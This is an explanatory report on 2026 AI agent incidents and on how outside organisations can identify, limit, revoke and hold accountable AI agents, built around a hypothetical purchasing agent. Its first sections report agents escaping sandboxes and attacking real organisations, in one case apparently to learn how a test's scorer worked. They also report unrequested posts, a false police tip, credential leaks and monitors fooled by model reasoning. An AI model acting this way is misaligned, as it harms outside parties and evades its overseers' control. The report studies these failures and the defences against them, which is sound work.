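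In July, Anthropic presented the first three incidents as mainly operational failures. By its account, the models attacked real systems because the prompt had led them to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributes the incidents to false information in the test environment.

Anthropic's September assessment is more critical of its models. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's written reasoning. It now identifies two problems: the models tend to interpret evidence in favour of continuing, and they are willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

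The main evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the original record, change the information it is given and see whether it acts differently. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

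These experiments suggest that clear instructions reduce the risk with some models but can't replace a closed network. None of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope, so the incidents don't show how the models would have treated an explicit limit. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is a good argument for sandboxes, at least for work that doesn't need the internet.

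### Sandbox escapes and government sites

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a sandboxed test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had therefore failed to isolate the test environment from the internet and the agents from one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face primarily to find out how the evaluation's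 scorer worked, so that they could do well on the test.

Anthropic had seen a milder escape in the spring. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to try to leave its sandbox, and it did. One of them learned of the escape through an unexpected email from the model, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The model also published details of the escape on several websites without being asked.

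In September OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. The agent was doing research at the time, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Reportedly, it gained access on 18 June and the Australian government learned of this 12 weeks later, on 10 September. These dates are less well supported than those in Anthropic's reports.

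The Insider also reports that OpenAI's agents interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, a research lab, recorded a simple, unsuccessful attack by agents presumably linked to OpenAI on the US Education Department's website.

### The UK test with internet access on

The UK AI Security Institute tested agents with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' classifiers off. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in tests that involved real external systems. The actions reportedly occurred in 10 of the Institute's 122 runs.

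That is 8.2% of runs. Because there were so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%, assuming the runs were independent.

Anthropic's July review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The UK rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, but it covers "unsanctioned actions", which may be much less serious than the intrusions into real organisations' systems that Anthropic counted. Many of the runs in Anthropic's review may never have used the internet. Its search also missed the transcripts that contained the January incident.

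The manufacturer can't use either figure to predict how often its agent will misbehave. The UK tests gave agents cybersecurity tasks, which reward getting past obstacles, and removed a safeguard that released products have. Break-ins are probably far rarer in ordinary purchasing work. The tests give little indication of whether smaller actions, such as submitting an unwanted form, would be more or less common there. A classifier that looks for malicious software isn't designed to block a polite request for a service visit.

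Even a low rate can produce regular incidents. If a company ran its agents 1,000 times a day, and the share of runs with unsanctioned actions was a hundredth of that in the UK test, it would have an affected run on most days. The manufacturer would learn more by reviewing a few hundred of its own agent's runs and counting the unwanted actions in outside systems.

### Cases from ordinary companies

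Documented cases from companies that only use agents are much rarer. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two that NordLayer, a security vendor, found with its monitoring product.

In the first case, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also contained production passwords and credentials for the company's personnel system. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later found a copy of the project without the file, it collected all the credentials it could find in the computer's settings. It eventually pointed out the leak and advised the engineer to replace the credentials.

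As in the Cowork case, the data left by a route the product used for its work. A credential broker would have kept the real passwords out of the file. A registry entry listing the agent's purpose as "reviews code" would have been accurate but included nothing about the passwords.

In the second case, an employee wanted an assistant to read pages in Confluence, a service for company documents, but the company's approved connector didn't allow it. The employee asked whether a separate access token would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The case shows that a limit on one connector doesn't protect the data if the same service accepts another credential. It isn't really a case of an agent acting on its own, because the idea came from the employee.

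TechRadar doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check the details, and NordLayer profits from concern about such leaks. The cases are still plausible because the actions were simple.

The small number of published company cases is weak evidence that few exist. Companies have little reason to publish their mistakes, and many may not notice them. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that a company without good monitoring might not know if its agents were doing unwanted things. Paul Cragg of NormCyber, another security company, added that an agent may take an action nobody intended and then report that the task went fine.

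Cyber evaluations produce more dramatic incidents than office work would, because they reward persistence and run many thousands of times, often without the safeguards of released products. The laboratories also disclosed most of the laboratory cases themselves and decided what to search for. METR's work on Hugging Face is an exception, and Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of the four cyber incidents.

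### Who noticed, and when

In most of the cases with known dates, the affected organisation didn't notice anything. The agent's developer found out later and told it.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the other side knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by an early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September |
| Attacks by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | Earliest in April | Anthropic, by 24 July | 27 July for two organisations; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |
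| Medicare portal | 18 June, reportedly | Unclear | 10 September, reportedly |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection, but nine days is still a long time to wait before reporting a false statement in a murder case. In July the company had contacted the organisations only three days after identifying the incidents.

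Hugging Face noticed an attack by hundreds of agents within days. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, even though a model had copied credentials and data from one of the affected companies. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't take a supplier's silence as evidence that its own agent behaved well.

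Anthropic attributes its own delay to the fact that it usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. The runs in the four cyber incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would often have had time to intervene. To search afterwards, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. A food manufacturer with one purchasing agent has a much easier task and could check every order and email on the day the agent sends it.

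### Which controls failed

The table assumes that the registry has an accurate entry for every agent. "Technically permitted" means that the agent didn't have to defeat a technical control, even if rules or the law prohibited the action.

| Case | State of the sandbox | Would a complete registry have changed the outcome? | Was the action technically permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip and government forms | Irrelevant; the tasks used live websites | No | Yes |
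| Paid public data | Irrelevant | No | Yes; the tokens worked without payment |
| University server | Irrelevant | No | No; the agent exploited a flaw |
| Shortened web addresses | Irrelevant; the limit was in the fetch tool | No | Yes, because the limit didn't cover the shortened address |
| Four cyber evaluations | Misconfigured | No | Reaching the internet, yes; entering the outside systems, no |
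| Hugging Face | Breached | Probably not, though it might have sped up tracing | No |
| Mythos Preview's posts | Breached, on the researchers' instructions | No | Leaving the sandbox, no; posting, probably |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| UK test | Irrelevant; internet access was on | No | Internet access, yes; the actions themselves varied or are unclear |
| Company passwords | Absent or too permissive | Only if a reviewer had checked the files the agent could read | Yes |
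| Confluence pages | Irrelevant | Perhaps, by revealing the second credential | Yes; the service accepted the token |

Only two of these cases involved agents that defeated a sandbox, and in one of them the researchers had asked the agents to try. The failure in the four cyber evaluations was more ordinary, in that everyone relied on the network being closed without checking that it was. Testing the sandbox before each run would have taken little effort compared with the search that followed.

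A registry would have made little difference because the developers already knew which models they were testing and why. The false tip could still have gone out even if an entry for the Haiku test had listed the right owner, model and purpose. An enforcement point, such as a gateway that refused every unlisted destination, would have stopped the attacks from the misconfigured tests if all their traffic had passed through it. The gateway would also have made the Haiku test impossible, because nobody can list randomly chosen websites in advance.

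The most relevant cases for the manufacturer are those in which the action was technically permitted. A stronger sandbox would not have stopped the tip, just as it wouldn't stop the order for 400 bearings.

### How the laboratories responded

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the changes Anthropic made before restarting the evaluations. A new classifier checks for attempts to escape a test or use an unexpected internet connection. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

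It reviewed recent internal tests run in its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems it shouldn't have. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, which fits the pattern of the July incidents.

Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow similar practices. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default, apart from a connection to the model, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task often looks elsewhere for a solution. The prompt should state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still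 applies if the connection turns out to be open.

Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. Auto mode avoids this problem because its reviewer isn't given the agent's reasoning.

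The newer models also did better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models correctly stated, before acting, that the environment was simulated.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The UK AI Security Institute is building network controls that restrict when agents can use the internet, and live monitoring to detect and block harmful agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

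In October Anthropic cut live internet access for all of its internal evaluations. An earlier cutoff had covered only cyber tests and some other high-risk ones. The new cutoff will last until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. When Anthropic tested its current measures on the cases in the October report, they blocked every one, but they may do less well on behaviour the company hasn't seen before.

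The October report announces no change to web access in Anthropic's products for customers, which would be much less useful without it. A laboratory can run many of its tests on saved copies of websites, but the spare-parts agent needs the real portal, so the manufacturer has to adopt the other practices. The manufacturer could tell the agent which forms it may submit on which sites, require the clerk's approval for any other form, and let the agent close a task as "not possible" without looking for another way to do it.

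## What can an outside organisation learn about an agent, and how fast can it be shut out?

Even if the manufacturer adopts all of these practices, its supplier can't see them. When the spare-parts agent orders 40 bearings, the supplier's portal receives a web request and a login, and the sales office may receive an email. The supplier can't look up agent-0417 or its €2,000 limit in the manufacturer's private registry. Before shipping the bearings, the supplier would want to know four things, and each needs a different kind of proof.

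| What the supplier wants to know | What would prove it | What it has if the agent uses the clerk's login |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | Evidence that a language model is choosing the actions | Nothing |
| Whose agent is it? | A key or credential that only one known party holds | The clerk's name and the customer account |
| What may it do? | A statement of limits from someone entitled to set them | Whatever the account permits |
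| Is that authority still valid? | A recent answer from whoever granted it | A password that still works |

To the portal, the clerk, the agent and a thief with the clerk's password all look the same.

Strong proof of one fact about an agent can leave others unproven. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), which looks for ways to verify that a model is taking part in a web session, points out that a simple script can also use an authenticated agent identity. The supplier could therefore know whose software sent the order without knowing whether a model chose it. For most orders this hardly matters, because an unwanted order of bearings costs the same to pack whether a model or a script placed it. It matters more if the supplier's terms reserve the portal for named employees.

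### Signed web requests

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name their software sends and the network address they use. But any program can copy a name, and cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. The Web Bot Auth protocol adds a cryptographic signature to each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its rules in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

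1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address of the public key.
3. The portal, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the portal can log, limit, allow or block requests by that address.

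A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

The signature may not cover the order itself. It must cover the domain the agent is contacting, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that it covers the body of a request only if the agent adds and signs a digest, a short code computed from the content. A portal would normally receive the quantity in the body, so if faulty software between the agent and the portal changed 40 to 400, the signature could still be valid.

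A signature may also identify the company hosting an agent when the supplier needs to know which customer is using it. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which hosts agents for other companies, signs their browser traffic with one key for the whole service. If the spare-parts agent ran there, the supplier could confirm that the order came through Amazon but not which customer sent it. Rijo reports that Amazon plans to offer keys for individual customers.

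Companies began using the protocol before the IETF adopted it. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and built it into its programme for verified bots that July. The IETF's working group adopted the draft only on 1 September 2026 and can still change it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a service similar to Cloudflare's, in which Akamai checks signatures and each customer decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the sender. Google signs only some requests from some agents and advises websites to keep relying mainly on the older checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*.

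### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

A signature on a web request doesn't show that the purchasing clerk authorised the agent to act. To show this, the manufacturer could use token exchange, an extension that the IETF published in 2020 for OAuth, the most common standard for access tokens.

The clerk logs in to the manufacturer's identity service and receives a token. The agent sends this token and its own credential to the service. If the manufacturer's rules let the agent act for the clerk, the service issues a new token that names the clerk as the user and agent-0417 as the "actor". The new token also has an expiry time and usually a list of permissions. The agent presents it to the portal, which checks the issuer's signature and can record both names.

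This proves that the manufacturer's identity service authorised that agent to act for that clerk, but not that the clerk knows about the 40 bearings. An ordinary token doesn't even prove that agent-0417 is the sender, since anyone who obtains a copy can use it. The supplier also has to agree in advance to accept tokens from the manufacturer's service, which is a lot of work to take on for a customer that buys a few bearings a month.

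OAuth permissions are often too coarse. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but has no standard way to match permissions to an agent's abilities. A token might permit "create orders" without specifying a quantity. They also cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. A company that runs its agents on shared keys has no agent name to put in the token.

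Two standards bodies are working to close this gap. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, has proposed "on-behalf-of" tokens that distinguish an agent from the person it acts for. It has also proposed a way to ask that person for consent through a separate channel, such as a phone. Otsuka and colleagues argue that asking people for consent can't keep up with autonomous agents. They are probably right about an agent that makes thousands of requests an hour, but the clerk could easily confirm six orders a month.

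The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, but Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the centre has asked industry how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Another NIST centre started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. NIST therefore has no finished standard for agent identity that the supplier could require its customers to meet.

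There is more agreement on the aim than on the method. A report on AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, includes traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for people and agents with the backing of 54 governments. But governments still have to decide who must follow a standard and what happens to those who don't, because, as Biometric Update points out, the standard itself can't settle either question.

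### Agent descriptions and payment mandates

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. An agent that accepts requests publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, provider, skills, address and accepted login methods. If the supplier ran a sales agent, the spare-parts agent could read the sales agent's card, log in using one of the listed methods and ask for a quote.

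The card describes the agent that receives requests, so the supplier would learn little from A2A about the buyer's agent unless that agent also published a card. A company can sign a card to show that nobody has changed it since, but the skills it lists are still the company's own description. Otsuka and colleagues classify A2A as a partial solution because it leaves identity and authorisation to other protocols. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) say in *Law at the Speed of AI* that A2A and MCP are maturing quickly but can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

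Of these mechanisms, a signed payment mandate comes closest to giving the supplier the information it wants about an order. The mandate records what the buyer has authorised and is signed with the buyer's key. Google announced a system that uses these mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the buyer is present, they approve the exact basket and price; otherwise, they sign conditions in advance.

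The clerk might sign a mandate for one type of bearing from one supplier, up to €2,000, until the end of the month. The agent attaches the mandate to its order, and the supplier or the payment provider compares the two. An order of 400 bearings for €20,000 fails the comparison, even if the manufacturer's own gateway let it through. The comparison doesn't check whether the factory needs the bearings, so an unnecessary order of 40 would pass.

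The mandate proves that someone with the buyer's key approved those limits, but the supplier still has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the clerk was allowed to spend the money. The mandate also does not cover an agent changing the delivery address or revealing a competitor's price.

Rijo reports that Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare in October 2025 on systems for payments by agents, the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, which use the same basis as Web Bot Auth. Rijo also reports that Mastercard's system later carried the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. These systems help a shop recognise an agent that pays by card, but they would probably do little for a manufacturer that pays its suppliers by bank transfer after 30 days.

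### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

Suppose the manufacturer gives its agent a token that lasts 60 minutes. After five minutes, an engineer notices strange orders and revokes the token, but the agent keeps sending ten requests a minute. The number that still succeed depends on how the portal checks the token.

Many services check only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, because they can do this without contacting anyone. Such a portal cannot detect the withdrawal, so it accepts the token for the remaining 55 minutes. Alternatively, the portal can use a standard OAuth method to check with the issuer whether the token is still valid. The number of requests it accepts after the withdrawal is then at most the request rate multiplied by the time left on the token or the time between checks, whichever is shorter.

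| How the portal checks | Longest delay after withdrawal | Further requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time only | 55 minutes | Up to 550 |
| Expiry time only, with a 10-minute token | 5 minutes | Up to 50 |
| Asks the issuer every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Up to 100 |
| Asks the issuer at least once a minute | 1 minute | About 10 |
| Asks the issuer before every request | Almost none | None, apart from any already in progress |

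The manufacturer can shorten the lifetime of its tokens without the supplier's help, although the agent then has to renew them more often. The supplier has to make the other improvements, and they make the portal depend on the manufacturer's identity service. If that service is down, the portal has to either reject valid orders or accept orders it can't check.

Even ten requests are enough to place ten orders of 400 bearings. A sensible portal would therefore query the issuer before accepting an order and use a quicker check for a price lookup. The example also counts time only from when the engineer notices the problem. By then the agent has made 50 requests, and in most of the 2026 incidents with known dates, nobody noticed for weeks or months.

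Revoking a signing key can take longer. Rijo notes that the only way to revoke a key in Web Bot Auth is to remove it from the published list, and that the removal takes effect at each website only when the site refreshes its copy. If the portal refreshed its copy once a day, the same agent could send up to 14,400 more requests with valid signatures.

The supplier can suspend the customer account itself without waiting for the manufacturer. This works quickly, but it also locks out every employee who uses the account.

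### Authority passed to another agent

Withdrawing access is harder when an agent has shared its authority with another agent. Suppose that at minute 3 the spare-parts agent obtains a second token for a haulier's agent, which needs to arrange collection on the supplier's portal. This token also lasts 60 minutes, so it expires at minute 63. At minute 5 the engineer withdraws the first token, but the second remains valid. Even if the portal checks with the issuer every minute, the haulier's agent can continue for another 58 minutes and make 580 requests at the same rate.

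The token exchange standard leaves it to each implementation whether withdrawing a token also cancels the tokens made from it. To cancel them all, the issuer has to record which token each one was made from. The issuer can also make every token expire no later than the one it was made from, in which case the haulier's token would expire at minute 60.

These measures work only while one issuer controls the whole chain. If the haulier's own identity service issues a third token to a warehouse's agent, the manufacturer has no record of it and has to ask the haulier to withdraw it. A token can list the agents earlier in the chain, but the standard requires services to consider only the current one when they decide on access. Otsuka and colleagues say each step should narrow the permissions, but no deployed standard lets an outsider verify this across several steps. They consider this the central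 gap in accountability. Until outsiders can verify it, the manufacturer would do better to have the haulier log in with its own account at the supplier.

### Many users behind one agent

A popular AI assistant may act for thousands of people, and a website can't tell them apart. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* repeats Cloudflare's example of a human personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client using her to guess passwords, it can only ban her, which also locks out the other three.

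On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, a digital identity company, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, a framework that combines different levels of user identification with reputation and accountability. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the framework's hashed user ID, a scrambled identifier that lets a site block one account behind a shared agent. The two companies haven't named the members of their coalition and are still forming a working group, so a supplier can't rely on the framework yet.

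Giving a user the same identifier everywhere would let websites warn each other about an abuser, but it would also let them track everyone else. Using a different identifier on each site would protect privacy better, but someone blocked by one shop could start again at the next.

### How many agents identify themselves

All of these mechanisms need the agent to cooperate, and most agents apparently don't. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose Labs classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose classed 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of known-bot sessions. On these figures, a website that blocked every undeclared agent would mostly turn away legitimate ones.

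Arkose Labs sells tools for detecting and managing agents, and the result depends on its own classification. The company says it judges intent by behaviour rather than identity. The data leave out agents that imitate people well enough to escape detection, so the real share of agents that don't disclose themselves could be higher. If Arkose mistakes some people for agents, the real share would be lower.

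The company's publicity also describes the result in different ways. Arkose Labs' *Personal AI Like Muse Is Already Your Customer* refers to legitimate sessions with a verified signature, while Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) says that personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. These measures differ because an agent can give its name without signing its requests. The exact share is therefore less certain than "97.7%" suggests, but the figure would have to be very wrong for most agents to be disclosing what they are.

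*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found no developer documentation of disclosure by default for 21 of them. Six explicitly used browser names and network addresses that resemble those of human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, though Google and Amazon now sign some of theirs. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of recognising browsing agents by their technical traits, concludes that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective when agents don't identify themselves.

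Bots can also impersonate agents that don't sign their requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports data that Cequence, a security company, collected from its customers between May and November 2026. Of the visits made under the names of agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, 63% were probing for keys, configuration files and similar secrets. Cequence cautions that this doesn't implicate Perplexity, because any bot can use the name. The impersonation gives Perplexity a good reason to sign its requests and websites a good reason to check signatures.

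The stakes are rising. Among the established agents that Cequence tracked, the share of visits that involved logging in, booking, buying, paying or managing an account grew from 1.4% in May to 13% in November.

### Registries that outsiders can consult

Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update. Cloudflare has also published a format for registries of signing keys. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (June 2026), an individual contribution, would standardise the details an operator gives about a signing agent. Such lists help a website find the right key, but they don't show whether the clerk authorised an order.

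*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a national registry for a new type of legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own each A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. The registry would list each A-corp with its owners and public keys.

The registry could also list what each key can be used for, such as committing the A-corp to obligations of up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. If the spare-parts agent had such an entry with a €2,000 limit, the supplier's portal could check the agent's signature and limit before accepting an order. It would then reject an order for €20,000. The registry would help answer all of the supplier's questions except whether a model is really making the choices.

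Arbel and colleagues believe voluntary registration won't be enough. A pedestrian can't choose which company's delivery robot to meet, dishonest agents may present false credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they deal with. They therefore propose that agents taking economically significant actions must register and that businesses must check them.

### What counts as one agent

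A public registry also needs a rule for counting agents. Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which the Claude app offers to speed up a user's home connection and the user accepts. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI asks why the user's network has been using a defence contractor's network. One agent that approved a connection had called itself a version of Claude, but no one claims it, and some of the other agents no longer exist. The original Claude and its 17 copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

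The same difficulty can arise in a purchasing department. Suppose the manufacturer runs three copies of its agent one morning. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between a trained model, a configured agent, a running program and a delegated authority. Here, the manufacturer has one model, one configuration, three running programs and one authority to spend €2,000. If the supplier allows one order per agent per day, the manufacturer may be entitled to one order or three, depending on which of these the supplier counts as an agent.

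Arbel and colleagues avoid the problem by counting A-corps rather than software. An action belongs to an A-corp if it bears that A-corp's digital certificate, however many copies or models took part. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an action to a human owner "thin" identity. This part of the proposal would work with today's agents. The manufacturer is already a company with property and a legal name, so it could probably register its agents' keys under its existing company number.

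The A-corp proposal also calls for "thick" identity, a stable unit with coherent goals that the law can influence directly. It predicts that this will emerge because the AI systems that run an A-corp would share control of its money only with systems that share their goals, and because badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt. The prediction concerns systems much more independent than a purchasing agent, and the supplier can find out who ordered the bearings whether or not it is true.

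### Tiers modelled on company law

Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version that would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. They compare it to the law on identity checks, which is stricter for banks than for coffee shops. Company law makes similar distinctions between businesses. Applied to agents, the tiers might look like this:

| What the agent does | What its operator registers | Comparable business |
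|---|---|---|
| Reads public pages or sends questions | Nothing, or a signing key if it wants recognition | A person trading under their own name |
| Places orders within a modest limit | A verified owner, a key and the limit | A limited company with named directors |
| Handles other people's money or controls critical equipment | The same, plus proof of insurance and regular inspections | A bank, which also needs a licence and capital |

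The spare-parts agent would be in the middle tier, but keeping it there is hard because a connector update or a new instruction could give it abilities that belong in the top tier.

Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that would tie each AI system to an identified person or company. Each entry would link to legal terms that software can check whenever the agent acts. This would address the question of legal authority, but someone would first have to translate contracts and laws into terms a program can apply. They list testing in practice among the open questions.

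### Objections to a public registry

Publishing an agent's permissions could hurt its owner. A supplier that can see the agent is allowed to spend €2,000 has less reason to offer the bearings for €1,700. Arbel and colleagues would let an owner's identity stay hidden in ordinary transactions, as a bank keeps private who holds a card, but this wouldn't hide the spending limit. The registry could reveal only whether the agent is allowed to spend a specific amount, but a supplier could still find the limit by asking about several amounts.

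Some projects try to avoid identification altogether. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* describes Private Access Control Tokens, which would show a website that a human is involved without revealing who it is. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are helping to develop them for browsers, but had announced no launch date when the plan became public. An anonymous token may be enough to read a price page, but a supplier that ships goods before payment needs to know who will pay.

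Arbel and colleagues estimate that each check would take only 100 to 300 milliseconds. Most of the cost would come from verifying owners, keeping entries up to date and connecting thousands of portals to the registry. Microsoft alone has hundreds of thousands of agents, so a registry of individual agents would be much larger than Cloudflare's directory. A supplier that receives only two orders a week from agents might sensibly phone the customer instead of checking the registry.

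Small users could lose access. Otsuka and colleagues note the risk of a two-tier web in their assessment of the OpenID Foundation's work. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home may have no company, domain or staff to complete a registration. If large shops accept only registered agents, that person will have to use an agent from a big platform. A free bottom tier of registration would help if shops didn't demand more than the law required.

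A registry can also contain false entries. The supplier can check a signature to confirm that the key matches the entry, but the owner named there may be a shell company or a victim of identity theft. Arbel and colleagues propose civil and criminal penalties for false credentials, which would deter a domestic company more than a fraudster abroad. They acknowledge that a global system would eventually need countries to recognise each other's registries.

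Even an accurate registry entry doesn't show that an agent behaves well. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the best-known companies in AI, and their agents still caused most of the published incidents of 2026. If the agent that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police had signed its request, and the website had checked the signature, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic the same day instead of 81 days later, but the tip would still have been false.

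Cequence recommends that businesses identify the agents they serve but govern them by their behaviour. The supplier can start with its own sales records. If a customer has never bought more than 40 bearings at a time, the portal can hold an order for 400, whether a person or an agent placed it, until someone has called the clerk.

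## Who answers for the harm, and who must be told?

If nobody calls the clerk, the supplier will ship the 400 bearings and keep the €20,000. It might agree to a partial refund, but it has to give one only if the order didn't bind the manufacturer or the contract allows returns.

### Whether the mistaken order is binding

The main US text on contracts made by software is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It calls a program an "electronic agent" if it starts an action or responds to one without a person's review. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. A program can also form a contract with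 a person, such as a sales clerk who answers the agent's email. The manufacturer therefore can't escape the order just by showing that no employee saw it.

The supplier must still show that the order came from the manufacturer. The uniform act lets it do this in any way, including by showing that its login procedure is reliable. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and hold whoever uses it generally responsible for the results. The drafters assumed that such programs would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that later ones might act autonomously and left the courts to adapt.

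A manufacturer that pays in euros will probably be subject to another country's law. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* as a template for national legislatures, and it has no force in a country that hasn't enacted it. The UN Information Service (2024) describes it as a framework for automation in international contracts, including the use of AI. Its article on attribution assigns an automated system's action to the party that uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

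An optional article deals with surprises. As UNCITRAL words it, the supplier could not rely on the order if two conditions were both met:

1. The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

The manufacturer may find the first condition harder to meet than it looks. The supplier could argue that the manufacturer expected this kind of mistake, because agents are known to misread numbers and the manufacturer presumably set its €2,000 limit out of worry about large orders. The manufacturer has a better case on the second condition, because it had never bought more than 40 bearings at a time.

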